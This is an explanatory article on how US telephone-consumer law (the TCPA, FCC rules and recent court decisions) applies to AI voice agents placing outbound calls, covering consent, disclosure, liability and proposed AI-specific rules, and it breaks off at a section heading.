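# Regulating AI-Generated Voices in Outbound Calls and Telemarketing

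## How calling law works and how an AI caller works

An AI voice agent is software that recognizes speech, generates replies and delivers them in a synthetic voice during a live phone call. Businesses, political campaigns and charities can use one to place outbound calls to people who may never have asked for them. In the United States, the main law on unwanted calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which Congress wrote long before software could hold a conversation. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, writes the detailed rules under the Act.

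Calling law places its heaviest restrictions on robocalls, which are calls made with an autodialer or with an "artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that Congress left undefined. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Many robocalls are lawful, and some are welcome, such as a school's notice of a snow closure or a pharmacy's notice that a prescription is ready. Regulators, callers and consumer groups now argue about whether the rules for robocalls suit AI callers that can respond to what people say.

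### One call, from dialling to hang-up

Suppose a clinic wants its AI agent to call patients and move their appointments. The software takes a number from the clinic's list and tells a calling platform to dial it. When the call is answered, the agent has to work out whether it has reached a person. *FEND* (2026), a paper on this step, reports that 51.9% of answered calls in its authors' own traffic did not reach a live person. In 6.9% of answered calls, the agent reached another AI. That AI can often still put the agent through, so an agent that treats it as voicemail and hangs up may lose a chance to get through. The median detection time after pick-up was 2.0 seconds for a detector that listens for an AI's cadence, 3.2 seconds for one that looks for key phrases, and 8.9 seconds for one that waits for the voicemail beep.

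Once a patient says hello, the agent runs a loop:

1. Speech recognition turns the patient's words into text.
2. A language model receives the conversation so far, its instructions and a list of tools, meaning functions in the clinic's own software that it may use.
3. The model either writes a reply or uses a tool, reads the result and then writes a reply.
4. Speech synthesis reads the reply aloud, and the agent listens again.

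*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a tutorial, builds a hospital receptionist this way with five tools, including ones for checking availability and cancelling an appointment. The receptionist's median delays were 402 milliseconds for speech recognition, 457 for the model's first words and 221 for the first sound, and the tutorial estimates the typical wait at just under a second. Engineers shorten the wait by sending the first sentence to the synthesiser while the model is still writing the second.

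Such figures probably understate the delay slightly. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) timed agents from the listener's side in simulated negotiations over freight rates, and found that two common frameworks under-reported the listener's wait by 9% and 22%. Using a tool added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds regardless of the agent's design. The test also did not include the telephone network.

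OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, describes two alternatives to chaining separate stages together: a single speech model that takes in and produces audio, and a "full-duplex" model that can listen while it talks and hands harder work to a separate system. The person on the phone may notice smoother timing, but the designs hardly differ legally because a machine produces the voice in all of them. The call ends when the agent hangs up or transfers the patient to a staff member.

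A recorded message plays the same words whatever the person says, or at most branches when someone presses a key. With a soundboard, an older hybrid of the recording and the human caller, a live agent listens to the call and answers by clicking on recorded clips. With an AI voice agent, no human listens or speaks for the caller, yet the system can respond to an unexpected question better than a recording can. In 2020 the FCC held that the Act still applies to soundboard calls even though a live agent chooses the clips. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) extended that reasoning to AI voices.

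### The parties to a call

Several companies usually stand between the business that wants the call and the person who answers it. The business supplies the call list and the purpose. A voice-agent vendor builds the agent, often on speech and language models rented from a developer such as OpenAI. A calling platform connects that software to the telephone system. OpenAI's *Realtime API with SIP* tells developers to buy a number from a provider such as Twilio, which converts phone calls into internet traffic. The documentation for Plivo, another platform, describes a chain that runs from the phone call to Plivo, then to the agent software, and then to OpenAI's model.

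Phone companies connect the call. The originating provider puts it onto the network, intermediate providers carry it, and a terminating provider delivers it to the recipient. The FCC (2026) also counts resellers among these providers. Some of these companies digitally sign calls to vouch for the calling number, a system known as call authentication.

The FCC's rules distinguish the "seller," on whose behalf a call is made, from the "telemarketer," who initiates it. For sales calls to mobile phones, the ban covers anyone who initiates a call or causes someone else to, so a business cannot avoid it by hiring a vendor. The vendor's own liability is less clear. A vendor that only licenses software is probably at less risk than one that loads the call list and starts the campaign from its own account.

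### Two sets of restrictions

The Act is section 227 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, and two of its subsections matter most here. Section 227(b) forbids using an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms, unless the called person gave prior express consent (agreement given beforehand) or there is an emergency. It also restricts artificial and prerecorded voices, but not autodialers, on calls to home landlines.

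Section 227 defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and dial them. A clinic calling patients from its own list does not need such equipment. For most AI callers, therefore, section 227(b) applies because of the voice rather than the dialing equipment.

Section 227(c) restricts sales calls whether a human or a machine is speaking. Under it, the FCC bars sales calls to numbers on the national do-not-call registry, which dates from 2003, and to homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. The registry ban does not apply if the person has invited the call in a signed agreement. It also does not apply for 18 months after the person buys from the seller, or for three months after they inquire, unless they ask that seller to stop. The ban does not cover tax-exempt nonprofits. Each telemarketer must also keep a list of people who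 have told it to stop calling, act on each request within ten business days and honour it for five years.

A call covered by both sets of restrictions must satisfy both. A furniture shop may have a person call someone who bought from it last year, even if the customer's number is on the registry. If an AI voice agent makes the same call, the recent purchase still satisfies section 227(c), but the shop also needs the customer's consent to the artificial voice under section 227(b).

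The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) counts 73,028 complaints in 2024 under section 227(c), which covers sales calls, and 33,137 under section 227(b). Consumers therefore appear to complain more about sales calls, but one complaint can count toward both totals, and the section 227(b) total includes junk faxes.

### How much consent a call needs

How much consent a machine-voiced call needs depends on what it is for and which kind of phone rings. These are the ordinary rules in the eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the government's online text of 47 CFR 64.1200:

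| | Mobile phone | Home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Informational call | Prior express consent | None for up to three calls in any 30 days; prior express consent beyond that |
| Sales call | Prior express written consent | Prior express written consent |

Prior express written consent is a signed agreement, on paper or electronic, that names the phone number and clearly authorises sales calls by autodialer or artificial or prerecorded voice. The agreement must tell signers that they don't have to sign it to buy something. The FCC's rules prescribe no form for the looser tier of consent, and litigants still dispute what valid consent must contain.

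The landline exemption covers calls with no commercial purpose, commercial calls that contain no advertising, and calls by nonprofits. A political campaign can have an AI voice agent call a voter's landline up to three times in 30 days without consent, but needs consent to call the same voter's mobile even once. Health-care messages under the federal medical privacy rules are limited to one call a day and three a week on landlines. In every case the caller must let people opt out. The Congressional Research Service's summary omits these caps and describes non-advertising robocalls to landlines as unrestricted. Congress required the FCC to set the caps for exempt calls, and an FCC notice in the Federal Register later made compliance compulsory.

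The exemptions for calls to mobile phones are narrower. Parcel companies may announce a delivery, banks may warn of fraud, health-care providers may confirm appointments or send lab results, and prison phone services may arrange billing after a failed collect call. The call must be free to the recipient and not use up minutes in their phone plan. It must contain no marketing and should generally last a minute or less, though banks get extra time when they need an answer from the customer. Few conversations with an AI voice agent would finish in that time, so the clinic in the example would be safer relying on its patients' consent.

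Until November 2026, the bank exemption covered only calls to numbers that customers had supplied. The FCC's draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), records that both banks and consumer groups asked for that condition to be removed. The final order loosened the exemption from 25 November, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

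### What the machine must say

Even with consent, callers must follow the disclosure rules in 47 CFR 64.1200(b). Every artificial or prerecorded message must open by stating who is responsible for the call, and a business must give its registered name. The caller must also give a phone number during or after the message. For sales calls, and for exempt calls to landlines, the caller must also offer an automated way to opt out by voice or key press, with brief instructions, within two seconds of the identification. If the person opts out this way, the system must add their number to the caller's do-not-call list and hang up at once.

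An agent that understands "take me off your list" could plausibly serve as that opt-out mechanism, provided that it explains early how to opt out and ends the call when someone does. It could not open with small talk. Paragraph (b) requires the caller to identify the business, but not to reveal that the voice is synthetic. Another paragraph, on telemarketing, requires the caller to give "the name of the individual caller", which is a poor fit for software.

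A telemarketer may abandon no more than 3% of the calls that people answer. A call counts as abandoned if no live sales representative is on the line within two seconds of the person's greeting. A machine-voiced sales call does not count as abandoned if the recipient gave written consent and the message starts within the same two seconds. An AI agent that replies in about a second meets this limit, but one that looks up the customer's file before speaking may miss it.

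### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, also regulates sales calls through its Telemarketing Sales Rule (16 CFR part 310). Much of the rule parallels the FCC's rules. It bars sales calls to numbers on the do-not-call registry and requires a signed agreement before a seller delivers a prerecorded sales message. It also forbids deceptive sales pitches, whether a person or a machine delivers them. The rule does not cover appointment reminders or political calls, because they sell nothing. The FTC runs the registry and charges telemarketers for access to the numbers. Since 1 October 2026, access has cost $85 per area code, or $23,425 for the whole country (Rijo, 2026, *Telemarketers face $85 per area code*). Either agency can fine a caller who breaks the law.

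### Lawsuits by recipients

Recipients can sue as well, and for an ordinary company these lawsuits are often the larger risk. Under section 227(b), a person may claim their actual loss or $500 for each violation, whichever is greater. If the court finds that the caller acted wilfully or knowingly, it may award up to three times that amount.

Suppose an insurance broker has an AI voice agent call 20,000 mobile numbers once each to sell policies, without the owners' consent. Counting one violation per call, the broker owes $500 for each, or $10 million in total. If the broker knew it had no consent, the court may award up to $1,500 per call, or $30 million. Recipients do not have to show that they lost money. Few people would sue over $500, so the broker is at serious risk of owing the full amount mainly when lawyers combine the claims in a class action.

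Section 227(c) gives people a weaker right to sue than section 227(b). A person must have received more than one unlawful call from the same business within 12 months, the award is up to $500 instead of a fixed $500, and a business has a defense if it took due care to put reasonable safeguards in place. In the broker's case, nobody could sue under section 227(c), even if all 20,000 numbers were on the registry, because each person received only one call. Section 227(b) has no minimum number of calls and no such defense. A company that replaces its human sales staff with AI voice agents therefore takes on the greater legal risk of section 227(b), even if it calls the same list with the same pitch.

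### Why Congress singled out machine voices

In the findings that accompany the Act, Congress explained that people with home phones regarded automated or prerecorded calls as a nuisance and an invasion of privacy "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". On that view, a charity's recording intrudes much as a swindler's does, which helps explain why the restrictions in section 227(b) depend first on the kind of voice used and only then on whether the call is a sales pitch.

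The lines Congress chose to protect suggest it had other concerns. An unwanted call to an emergency line or hospital room can cause physical harm. The statute lists mobile phones next to services that charge the recipient for the call, and a separate clause prohibits using autodialers to tie up two or more of a business's lines at once. A human caller can cause each of these problems, but only one call at a time.

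That concern about scale applies fully to AI voice agents, since one program can hold thousands of conversations at once. The finding about nuisance is harder to apply, because it was based on what people in 1991 thought of machines that could not listen, answer questions or agree to call back later. In its 2024 ruling, the FCC accepted that some AI-generated calls might not deceive or annoy people, and concluded that recipients should decide for themselves by giving or withholding consent.

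## The view that robocall law already covers AI voices

On one view, the law Congress passed in 1991 already covers AI callers, because an AI voice is an artificial voice and a business needs the called person's consent before using one. The FCC unanimously adopted this view in February 2024 in a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law instead of making a new rule. The view's practical advantages are that courts already know how to apply section 227(b), the penalties are heavy, and nobody has to define artificial intelligence. But it depends on a few words that Congress wrote with other machines in mind, and since 2025 trial judges have been free to interpret those words for themselves.

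### What the FCC decided

The FCC considers AI voices artificial mainly "because a person is not speaking them". The test is whether a person is speaking during the call, so an AI voice counts as artificial no matter how lifelike it sounds, whether it fools the listener, or whether it is cloned from a real person. If the software plays recorded clips instead of generating speech, the call uses a "prerecorded voice" and the same restrictions apply.

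Before the ruling, the FCC asked the public whether AI might act as the functional equivalent of a real person, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition in Comment Letter* (2024). A yes could have led to an exemption for agents that converse well. The FCC refused to create one, holding that the Act does not allow an exemption for technology that claims to match a live agent. It also wanted to stop "unscrupulous businesses" from exploiting any doubt on the point. A vendor therefore cannot avoid section 227(b) by making its agent converse better.

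One of the two earlier decisions the FCC relied on was its own 2020 Soundboard Ruling, which held that having a live agent choose the clips "does not negate" the ban on starting a call with a prerecorded or artificial voice. If the ban applies even when a human is running the call, it should apply more easily when there is no human on the caller's side. Soundboard clips are recordings, though, so the FCC could decide that case without defining "artificial".

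To interpret "artificial", the FCC turned to *Trim v. Reward Zone*, a 2023 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states. Trim had received marketing texts and argued that they contained a "prerecorded voice" because "voice" can mean any medium of expression. The Ninth Circuit (2023) held instead that a voice must be audible. In its reasoning, it described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence".

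The FCC quoted that phrase in a footnote. It fits AI callers almost perfectly, but *Trim* was about silent texts rather than AI calls, and the judges did not need the phrase to decide the case. That makes it dictum, which may persuade later judges but does not bind them. So when the FCC ruled in 2024, it had a helpful aside about AI and a precedent that a human's involvement does not excuse a machine voice, but no court decision that speech generated live by software is an artificial voice.

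### Why "illegal" is the wrong word

The headline of the FCC's news release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstates the ruling. A clinic may still have an AI voice agent call patients who have agreed to such calls, and the exceptions for emergencies and exempt calls remain. The ABA Banking Journal's headline the same day, *FCC rules that consent is required for AI-generated voices in outbound calls* (2024), was more accurate. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the agency's chair, also included the consent condition in her statement on the ruling, and *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2024) describes a prohibition on calling "without prior express consent".

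The word "makes" is also misleading, because the FCC's position is that the Act already restricted these calls and the agency only confirmed it. A person who received an AI call in 2023 can therefore argue that the Act covered that call.

The FCC's release, summarized in the Benton Institute's *FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal*, emphasized voice cloning in scams. Telephone fraud was already illegal, whether a person or a machine was speaking. The ruling simplified cases for state attorneys general, who could sue over the use of an AI voice without consent and would not also have to prove fraud. It adds a further violation for scammers who never meant to seek consent, but it may also determine whether an honest business replaces its call centre with AI voices.

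### Who backed the ruling and what it leaves out

In January 2024, twenty-six state attorneys general asked the FCC to treat "any type of AI technology that generates a human voice" as an artificial voice. USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, asked for explicit guidance saying the same. In USTelecom's *Statement on FCC AI Robocalls Ruling*, vice president Josh Bercu called the decision an important step in the right direction. Phone companies had little reason to object, since the ruling makes callers responsible for obtaining consent.

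The FCC noted that no commenter opposed its conclusions, which is some evidence that people who work with the Act found the FCC's reading natural. But without opposition, the FCC never had to answer the objections that a defendant with $10 million at stake would raise.

The ruling applies only to outbound calls. Someone who calls a clinic and reaches an AI receptionist has no claim under it, even if the clinic uses the same voice and software for its outbound calls. The FCC did not require callers to disclose that a voice is synthetic, though it proposed such a requirement six months later. It limited its conclusion to "current" AI technologies and did not discuss calls that a human starts and an AI finishes.

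Chatbots that send texts also fall outside the restriction on artificial voices. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Soliman v. Subway* (2024) that a voice must be audible, as the Ninth Circuit had in *Trim*. TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026) describes a judge applying that rule to dismiss a claim about chatbot texts. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, barely answered Delta's argument that no artificial voice was involved, and the judge treated this as a concession. The decision therefore adds little reasoning, but its result follows easily from the two appeals court rulings. A business that switches its AI agent from voice to text is no longer subject to this part of section 227(b), although texts can still raise questions under the autodialer and do-not-call rules.

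### Whether the statute's words are enough

Until 2025, many trial judges regarded FCC interpretations of the Act as binding. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2025 in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, a case about unsolicited faxes. The FCC had ruled that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts had followed the ruling because they thought they had to. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a district court must interpret the Act for itself, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it had told courts to stop deferring to agencies merely because a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable.

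The two decisions have unsettled much of the FCC's work under the Act, including its demand for written consent to sales calls. Several judges have since gone back to the words of the 1991 statute:

- In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that texts are not "telephone calls" for the purpose of do-not-call lawsuits. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes the decision as a potentially significant defense for businesses.
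- A federal judge in Texas had reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026 in *Alvarez v. Fiesta Nissan*. As the National Law Review reports, the judge relied on a broad definition of "call" from 1990.
- In September 2026 Judge Aileen Cannon in Florida declined to follow an earlier FCC order and held that mobile phone users cannot sue under the do-not-call provisions at all, according to Maatman, Riley and Garippo, in *Florida Federal Court Holds That The TCPA's Do-Not-Call Provisions Do Not Apply*.

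All three cases concern section 227(c), so none addresses the rule on artificial voices. But they show that a judge may now give little weight to how long the FCC has held a view, and the AI ruling is newer than the readings these courts examined.

A judge who set aside the 2024 ruling might turn to a dictionary, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Trim*, where it used one from 1989 that defined "voice" as sound from "the human larynx in speaking". An "artificial voice", the phrase Congress used, would then be an imitation of that sound made by other means, which is what a speech synthesiser produces, even though the definition of "voice" alone, taken literally, would exclude machines. The phrase had an obvious application in 1991, because companies had been selling machines that read typed text aloud since the 1980s. An AI voice agent also finishes by reading text aloud, but the text is written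 by a language model instead of a person.

The word "or" also supports the FCC's reading. Congress restricted calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and "artificial" would add nothing to "prerecorded" if it covered only recordings. A synthetic voice generating new sentences during the call is a clear example of a voice that is artificial but not prerecorded. The FCC's reading of the phrase looks sound even if a court does not defer to the agency.

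### The argument that a conversation is not a message

A defendant would do better to look at the words around the phrase. Congress wrote separate prohibitions for mobile phones and home landlines, and the wording differs:

| | Mobile phones | Home landlines |
|---|---|---|
| The act | "to make any call" | "to initiate any telephone call" |
| The means | "using ... an artificial or prerecorded voice" | "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" |
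| The purpose | No such words | "to deliver a message" |

The phrase "deliver a message" suggests one-way playback, in which a machine plays content that the sender settled in advance. In a conversation, the person who answers helps determine what the machine says next. Section 227(d), a neighbouring part of the Act, gives this reading some support. It directs the FCC to set standards for systems that "transmit" artificial or prerecorded voice messages, and it requires each message to identify the caller at its beginning. This language fits a recording better than a conversation. The history also supports this reading, since the machines of 1991 could not respond to what the listener said.

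An obvious difficulty is that the rule for mobile phones does not contain the phrase "to deliver a message." TCPAWorld's *PLAUSIBLE* (2025), a post on a blog that often sides with defendants, also observes that these words in the statute seem to apply only to landlines. A company that called someone's mobile could still try to argue that "artificial voice" implies playback wherever it occurs, but it would have to explain why Congress put the extra words in one clause and left them out of the other.

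The argument is not very convincing for landlines either. If an AI agent tells a patient that her appointment has moved to Thursday, it has delivered a message, even if she then asks about parking. A defendant would have a stronger argument for an open-ended call, such as a survey or a companionship service, because there may be no identifiable message. The Ninth Circuit compared the two clauses in January 2026, called them "comparable prohibitions" and attached no importance to the additional phrase.

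### How a call begins

That comparison came from a case that may matter more to AI callers than any argument about messages. In October 2020 the Republican National Committee (RNC) texted Jacob Howard a video of Ivanka Trump. The file downloaded to his phone automatically, but he had to tap it to hear her speak. Howard had not agreed to receive such messages, and he sued under both clauses of section 227(b).

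*What Does It Mean to Make a Voice Call* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, identifies "call", "voice", and "make" or "initiate" as the statutory terms at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026). The judges accepted that the RNC's text message was a call and that its video contained a prerecorded voice, but Howard lost two to one on "make" or "initiate". Judge Daniel Collins wrote for the majority that these words refer to how a call begins, so the Act restricts an artificial or prerecorded voice only when the caller uses it to begin the call. The RNC had begun this call with written words and a silent video file, and Howard heard the voice only because he chose to play the video.

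Collins tied this reading to the purpose of the Act, which was to spare people from answering the phone and finding a machine on the line. He gave the example of a live caller who asks whether the recipient would listen to a recording or complete an automated survey. On the majority's reading, the Act does not cover that call. He also argued that a ban on using a recorded voice at any point would have absurd results. A salesperson could break the law by playing recorded announcements, or even music with vocals, to a customer on hold.

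Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented. She wrote that Congress prohibited making "any call" using such a voice, and that the majority had in effect replaced "make" with "begin". She considered the video part of the call because it arrived together with the text. She also cited *Loyhayem v. Fraser Financial*, in which the same court had allowed a claim over a prerecorded voicemail without asking whether the call had begun with the recording. Collins replied that a person who plays such a voicemail hears the recording immediately.

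The hold-music example is a problem for Rawlinson's reading, but the majority's reading is awkward too, because it can make the legality of a ten-minute call depend on its first five seconds. A court could try to avoid both results by asking whether the machine voice carries out the main purpose of the call. An AI sales pitch would then count and hold music would not. That rule would be sensible, but it is hard to find in the statute's wording.

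Backman and Taub write in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (2026) that *Howard* appears to be the first federal appeals decision to draw the line so clearly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had filed a brief supporting Howard, objected that the judges had created an exemption Congress did not write, as the title of its *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026) indicates.

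A trial court in Illinois had reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* explains that the plaintiff in *Moore v. Farmers Group* spoke to a live operator who then tried to transfer him. A recording cut in to say that his number was on the do-not-call list and that the operator should not transfer the call. The judge held that to "make" a call is to dial, place or initiate it, by hand or by machine, and that a human had made this one. The plaintiff also suggested that the transfer was a second call inside the first, but the judge answered that the recording had, if anything, stopped that second call.

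*Moore* is a weaker precedent than *Howard*. It comes from a single trial judge, who was clearly influenced by the fact that the recording had halted the kind of sales call the Act restricts. Its definition of "make" also has to include opening the conversation, as it does in *Howard*. Nobody dials a phone with a voice, so if "make" meant only dialling, no caller could ever make a call "using" an artificial voice and the prohibition would never apply.

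### Three kinds of AI call

**The AI speaks first.** A patient answers the phone and hears the clinic's AI agent. Under *Howard*, this is the case Congress had in mind, because the person picks up and immediately finds a machine on the line. The FCC's ruling, the dictionary and *Trim* also support the conclusion that the clinic needs consent unless an exemption applies, even if the agent can answer questions. The one-way argument is the main textual objection, but it is weak for calls to mobile phones. Most AI voice agents that place calls today work this way, so the view that existing law already applies is probably right in the ordinary case.

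**A human opens and the AI takes over.** Suppose a person says, "Hello, I'm calling from Lakeside Insurance, let me put you through to our assistant," and the assistant is an AI. In the Ninth Circuit, this call probably falls outside section 227(b), because it closely resembles a call in which a live caller offers an automated survey. The survey recipient agrees to continue, so a court might treat an abrupt handover differently. But Collins's hold-music example involves no such agreement, and he stated the rule in terms of how the call begins.

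The FCC's ruling does little to close this gap. When the agency discussed soundboards, it also wrote of "initiating" a call with an artificial voice, and it treats "make" and "initiate" as interchangeable. The Soundboard Ruling and *Howard* can both be right, because a soundboard recording is usually the first thing the person hears. A plaintiff elsewhere in the country could urge a court to follow Rawlinson, or could revive the theory of a second call inside the first. That theory would be more likely to succeed than it was in *Moore*, where the machine voice stopped a sales pitch, because here it would start one. If the AI calls the person back later, that is a new call begun by a machine voice, so it needs consent.

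The gap could be commercially important. A salesperson who spends five minutes on each conversation can hold 12 an hour. One who spends ten seconds on each greeting and then hands over to an AI could in theory start 360. The business would pay for a little human labour but keep most of the advantage of automation, and it would avoid liability of at least $500 per call. It would still have to obey the do-not-call rules in section 227(c), but recipients have a weaker right to sue under those rules. If Congress was worried that machines let one caller disturb thousands of people, a rule that depends on the first few seconds of a call addresses that worry poorly.

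**Some software alters a person's voice as they speak.** Some call centres use AI to soften an agent's accent, and similar software can make one person sound like another. The speaker still chooses every word and hears every reply. Under the FCC's test, such a voice is not artificial, because a person is speaking. The phrase in *Trim* leads to the same conclusion, since the speech originates with a human and the software only modifies it. The recipient is talking to a live person, and the caller can disturb only one recipient at a time.

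The objection that the recipient hears sound produced by software would apply to almost every mobile call, because the network compresses the speaker's voice into data and the recipient's phone reconstructs the sound. A test based only on whether software produced the sound would classify ordinary conversations as robocalls.

Live cloning is harder to classify, because a person who speaks through an imitation of the recipient's daughter is still a person speaking. Yet the FCC also wrote that the Act covers technology that makes it appear "as though that person is speaking on the call", where "that person" is someone whose voice the software has copied from an audio clip. The agency was probably thinking of software that generates the words too, and a court could read the sentence either way. Impersonating the daughter to commit fraud would be unlawful in any case, so the uncertainty matters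 more for a business with a legitimate use for the technology, such as letting several human agents share an actor's licensed voice. No court seems to have considered voice alteration of either kind under the Act.

### No decision yet on a conversational AI caller

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether an AI voice agent that holds a live conversation uses an "artificial voice". The nearest ruling concerned the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire. Two companies involved in those calls asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not initiated the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. The judge refused in March 2025, the National Law Review reports. The calls played a recording of a cloned voice, so they used a prerecorded voice whatever "artificial" means. The case therefore does not settle how the Act treats AI agents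 that hold live conversations.

Courts may soon test this view more directly. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* describes a proposed class action, filed in Texas in July 2026, that accuses a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated telemarketing to find clients. The National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025) covers a complaint that tries to hold OpenAI and Twilio responsible for messages sent by a user of their services. That complaint concerns texts, so it is more likely to clarify who is responsible for an automated message than what counts as a voice. The allegations in both cases are unproven, and many such cases settle before a judge reaches the legal question.

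Whatever the statute means, plaintiffs must also give the court some concrete reason to think that the voice was a machine's, usually before the caller has handed over any records. The clues that a voice is recorded are familiar. Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2025) covers *Fluker v. Ally*, in which the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims that lacked such detail; one sign of a recording is that the speaker cannot be interrupted. In *Taylor v. Kit Insurance*, which TCPAWorld discusses, an Illinois court let a case proceed because the plaintiff had received identical voicemails.

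A good AI voice agent provides neither clue, because it stops talking when someone interrupts and can phrase the same offer differently on every call. The Act may well cover the call, but a person who cannot tell that the caller was a machine will have trouble filing a complaint that survives long enough for a court to rule that it does.

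## The view that AI callers need rules of their own

The main argument for separate rules for AI callers is about consent. Suppose a borrower signed a form in 2019 that let her lender make "artificial or prerecorded voice" calls. She probably pictured a recorded payment reminder. If the lender's AI voice agent now calls, asks what she earns and presses her to name a payment date, her old consent arguably covers the call, because the FCC has ruled that an AI voice is an artificial voice. Supporters of separate rules think she never agreed to such a conversation and that the lender should have to get new consent. A rule that made AI callers disclose that they are AI would also spare recipients from having to prove later that they had spoken to a machine.

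In August 2024 the FCC proposed separate rules for AI-generated calls. The rules, none of which are in force, would define an "AI-generated call", require callers to mention AI when they ask for consent and again when a call begins, and exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities.

### What would count as an AI-generated call

The FCC defines an AI-generated call as one that uses "computational technology or other machine learning," such as large language models and predictive algorithms, to process natural language and produce the voice or text that reaches the recipient. Like the Act's restriction on artificial voices, the definition covers only outbound calls.

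"Computational technology" is a very broad phrase. A clinic that uses a speech synthesiser to read a typed appointment reminder to 500 patients is probably making 500 AI-generated calls, even though the software decides nothing. The calls don't count as AI-generated if a receptionist records the same sentence and a computer plays it. Transaction Network Services, a telecoms company, had suggested covering only AI that creates content, not AI that classifies or predicts. That would exclude a system that uses AI only to choose the best hour to ring, but probably not the synthesised reminder.

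The FCC also asked whether it needed a definition, given that the Act already covers artificial voices. It recognized that without one, callers would not know which of their calls required the new notices. Separate rules therefore lose one advantage of relying on the 1991 Act, which can be applied without defining AI.

The definition also covers text messages, but only texts sent with an autodialer would need the new consent notice. Since most businesses contact people from their own lists, the notice requirement would rarely apply to texts.

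### Telling people about AI

The proposal would add a notice at up to two points, when the caller obtains consent and when the call begins:

| | Existing rule | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to an informational call | Prior express consent, spoken or written | Clear and conspicuous notice that the caller intends to use AI-generated voice or text |
| Consent to a sales call | Signed agreement | A statement that the signer specifically agrees to AI-generated content |
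| Start of a machine-voiced call | Name of whoever is responsible for the call | Disclosure of an AI-generated voice |

The FCC's explanation of its draft rules describes a notice that consent "may include" AI-generated calls, which a bank could add to its standard form without many customers noticing. The draft rule for sales calls is stricter, because the signer must agree to AI specifically. The draft wording for the start of a call would make callers disclose "whether" the voice is AI-generated, and it appears in a paragraph that governs every machine-voiced message. Taken literally, it would require a school that plays the head teacher's recorded snow-day announcement to add that the voice is not AI. The FCC's explanation shows that the agency meant only AI voices, so a final rule could correct this slip.

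In-call disclosure might cover some calls that the consent rule does not. After *Howard*, a call that a human starts and an AI continues probably needs no consent in the Ninth Circuit, because the machine voice does not begin it. But the disclosure would come at the beginning of the "message", and section 227(d), which lets the FCC set standards for machine-voiced messages, does not mention how a call starts. The AI might therefore still have to identify itself when it takes over, though no court has considered that reading.

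The FCC left the form of the disclosure open. It asked about fixed wording, a special tone and a visual badge, and told anyone who favoured fixed wording to address the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to dictate speech. A tone would be quick, but only people who had learned its meaning would understand it. Digimarc, a watermarking company, wanted AI voices to carry digital watermarks, but these would help only people whose phones or networks could detect them. A plain sentence such as "I'm an AI assistant calling from your clinic" takes about three seconds and needs no new equipment.

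The FCC was less sure how much such a sentence would add for someone who already hears the name of the business, a question researchers have since studied in experiments on disclosure. But the agency believed that people are entitled to know when a caller is an AI, so that they can choose whether to stay on the line. That argument would hold even if disclosure did not reduce fraud.

### Whether old consents carry over

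Many large companies place huge numbers of calls every day, relying on consents that satisfy the current rules. The FCC asked whether to let those consents remain valid indefinitely or for a limited time, or to apply the new notice requirement to them.

If old consents remain valid indefinitely, the borrower who signed in 2019 gets no new choice, and the notice mainly protects new customers. If they lapse, her lender must contact every customer again and will lose consent from those who never reply, including some who want the calls. The FCC also worried about exposing companies to lawsuits over practices that are lawful today. Damages are at least $500 per call, so a bank that misjudged which of its forms were still valid could owe a great deal.

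Separate consent for AI calls could also cause confusion. Someone might agree to automated calls, decline AI calls, and then receive a reminder read by a speech synthesiser. The caller would have broken the rule under the proposed definition, but the recipient might not be able to tell and might not care.

The FCC asked whether disclosure during the call would reduce the harm to people who had consented earlier. It probably would, because a borrower who hears at the start that the caller is an AI can withdraw her consent then, without the lender having to write to everyone first. Keeping old consents valid and requiring in-call disclosure looks like the most workable combination, although each person would still have to take one call before objecting.

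The agency also raised the possibility of letting people refuse AI calls while still receiving a company's other robocalls. It recognized that a company could abuse this by making people opt out several times to stop all its unwanted calls.

### Which calls carry the risk

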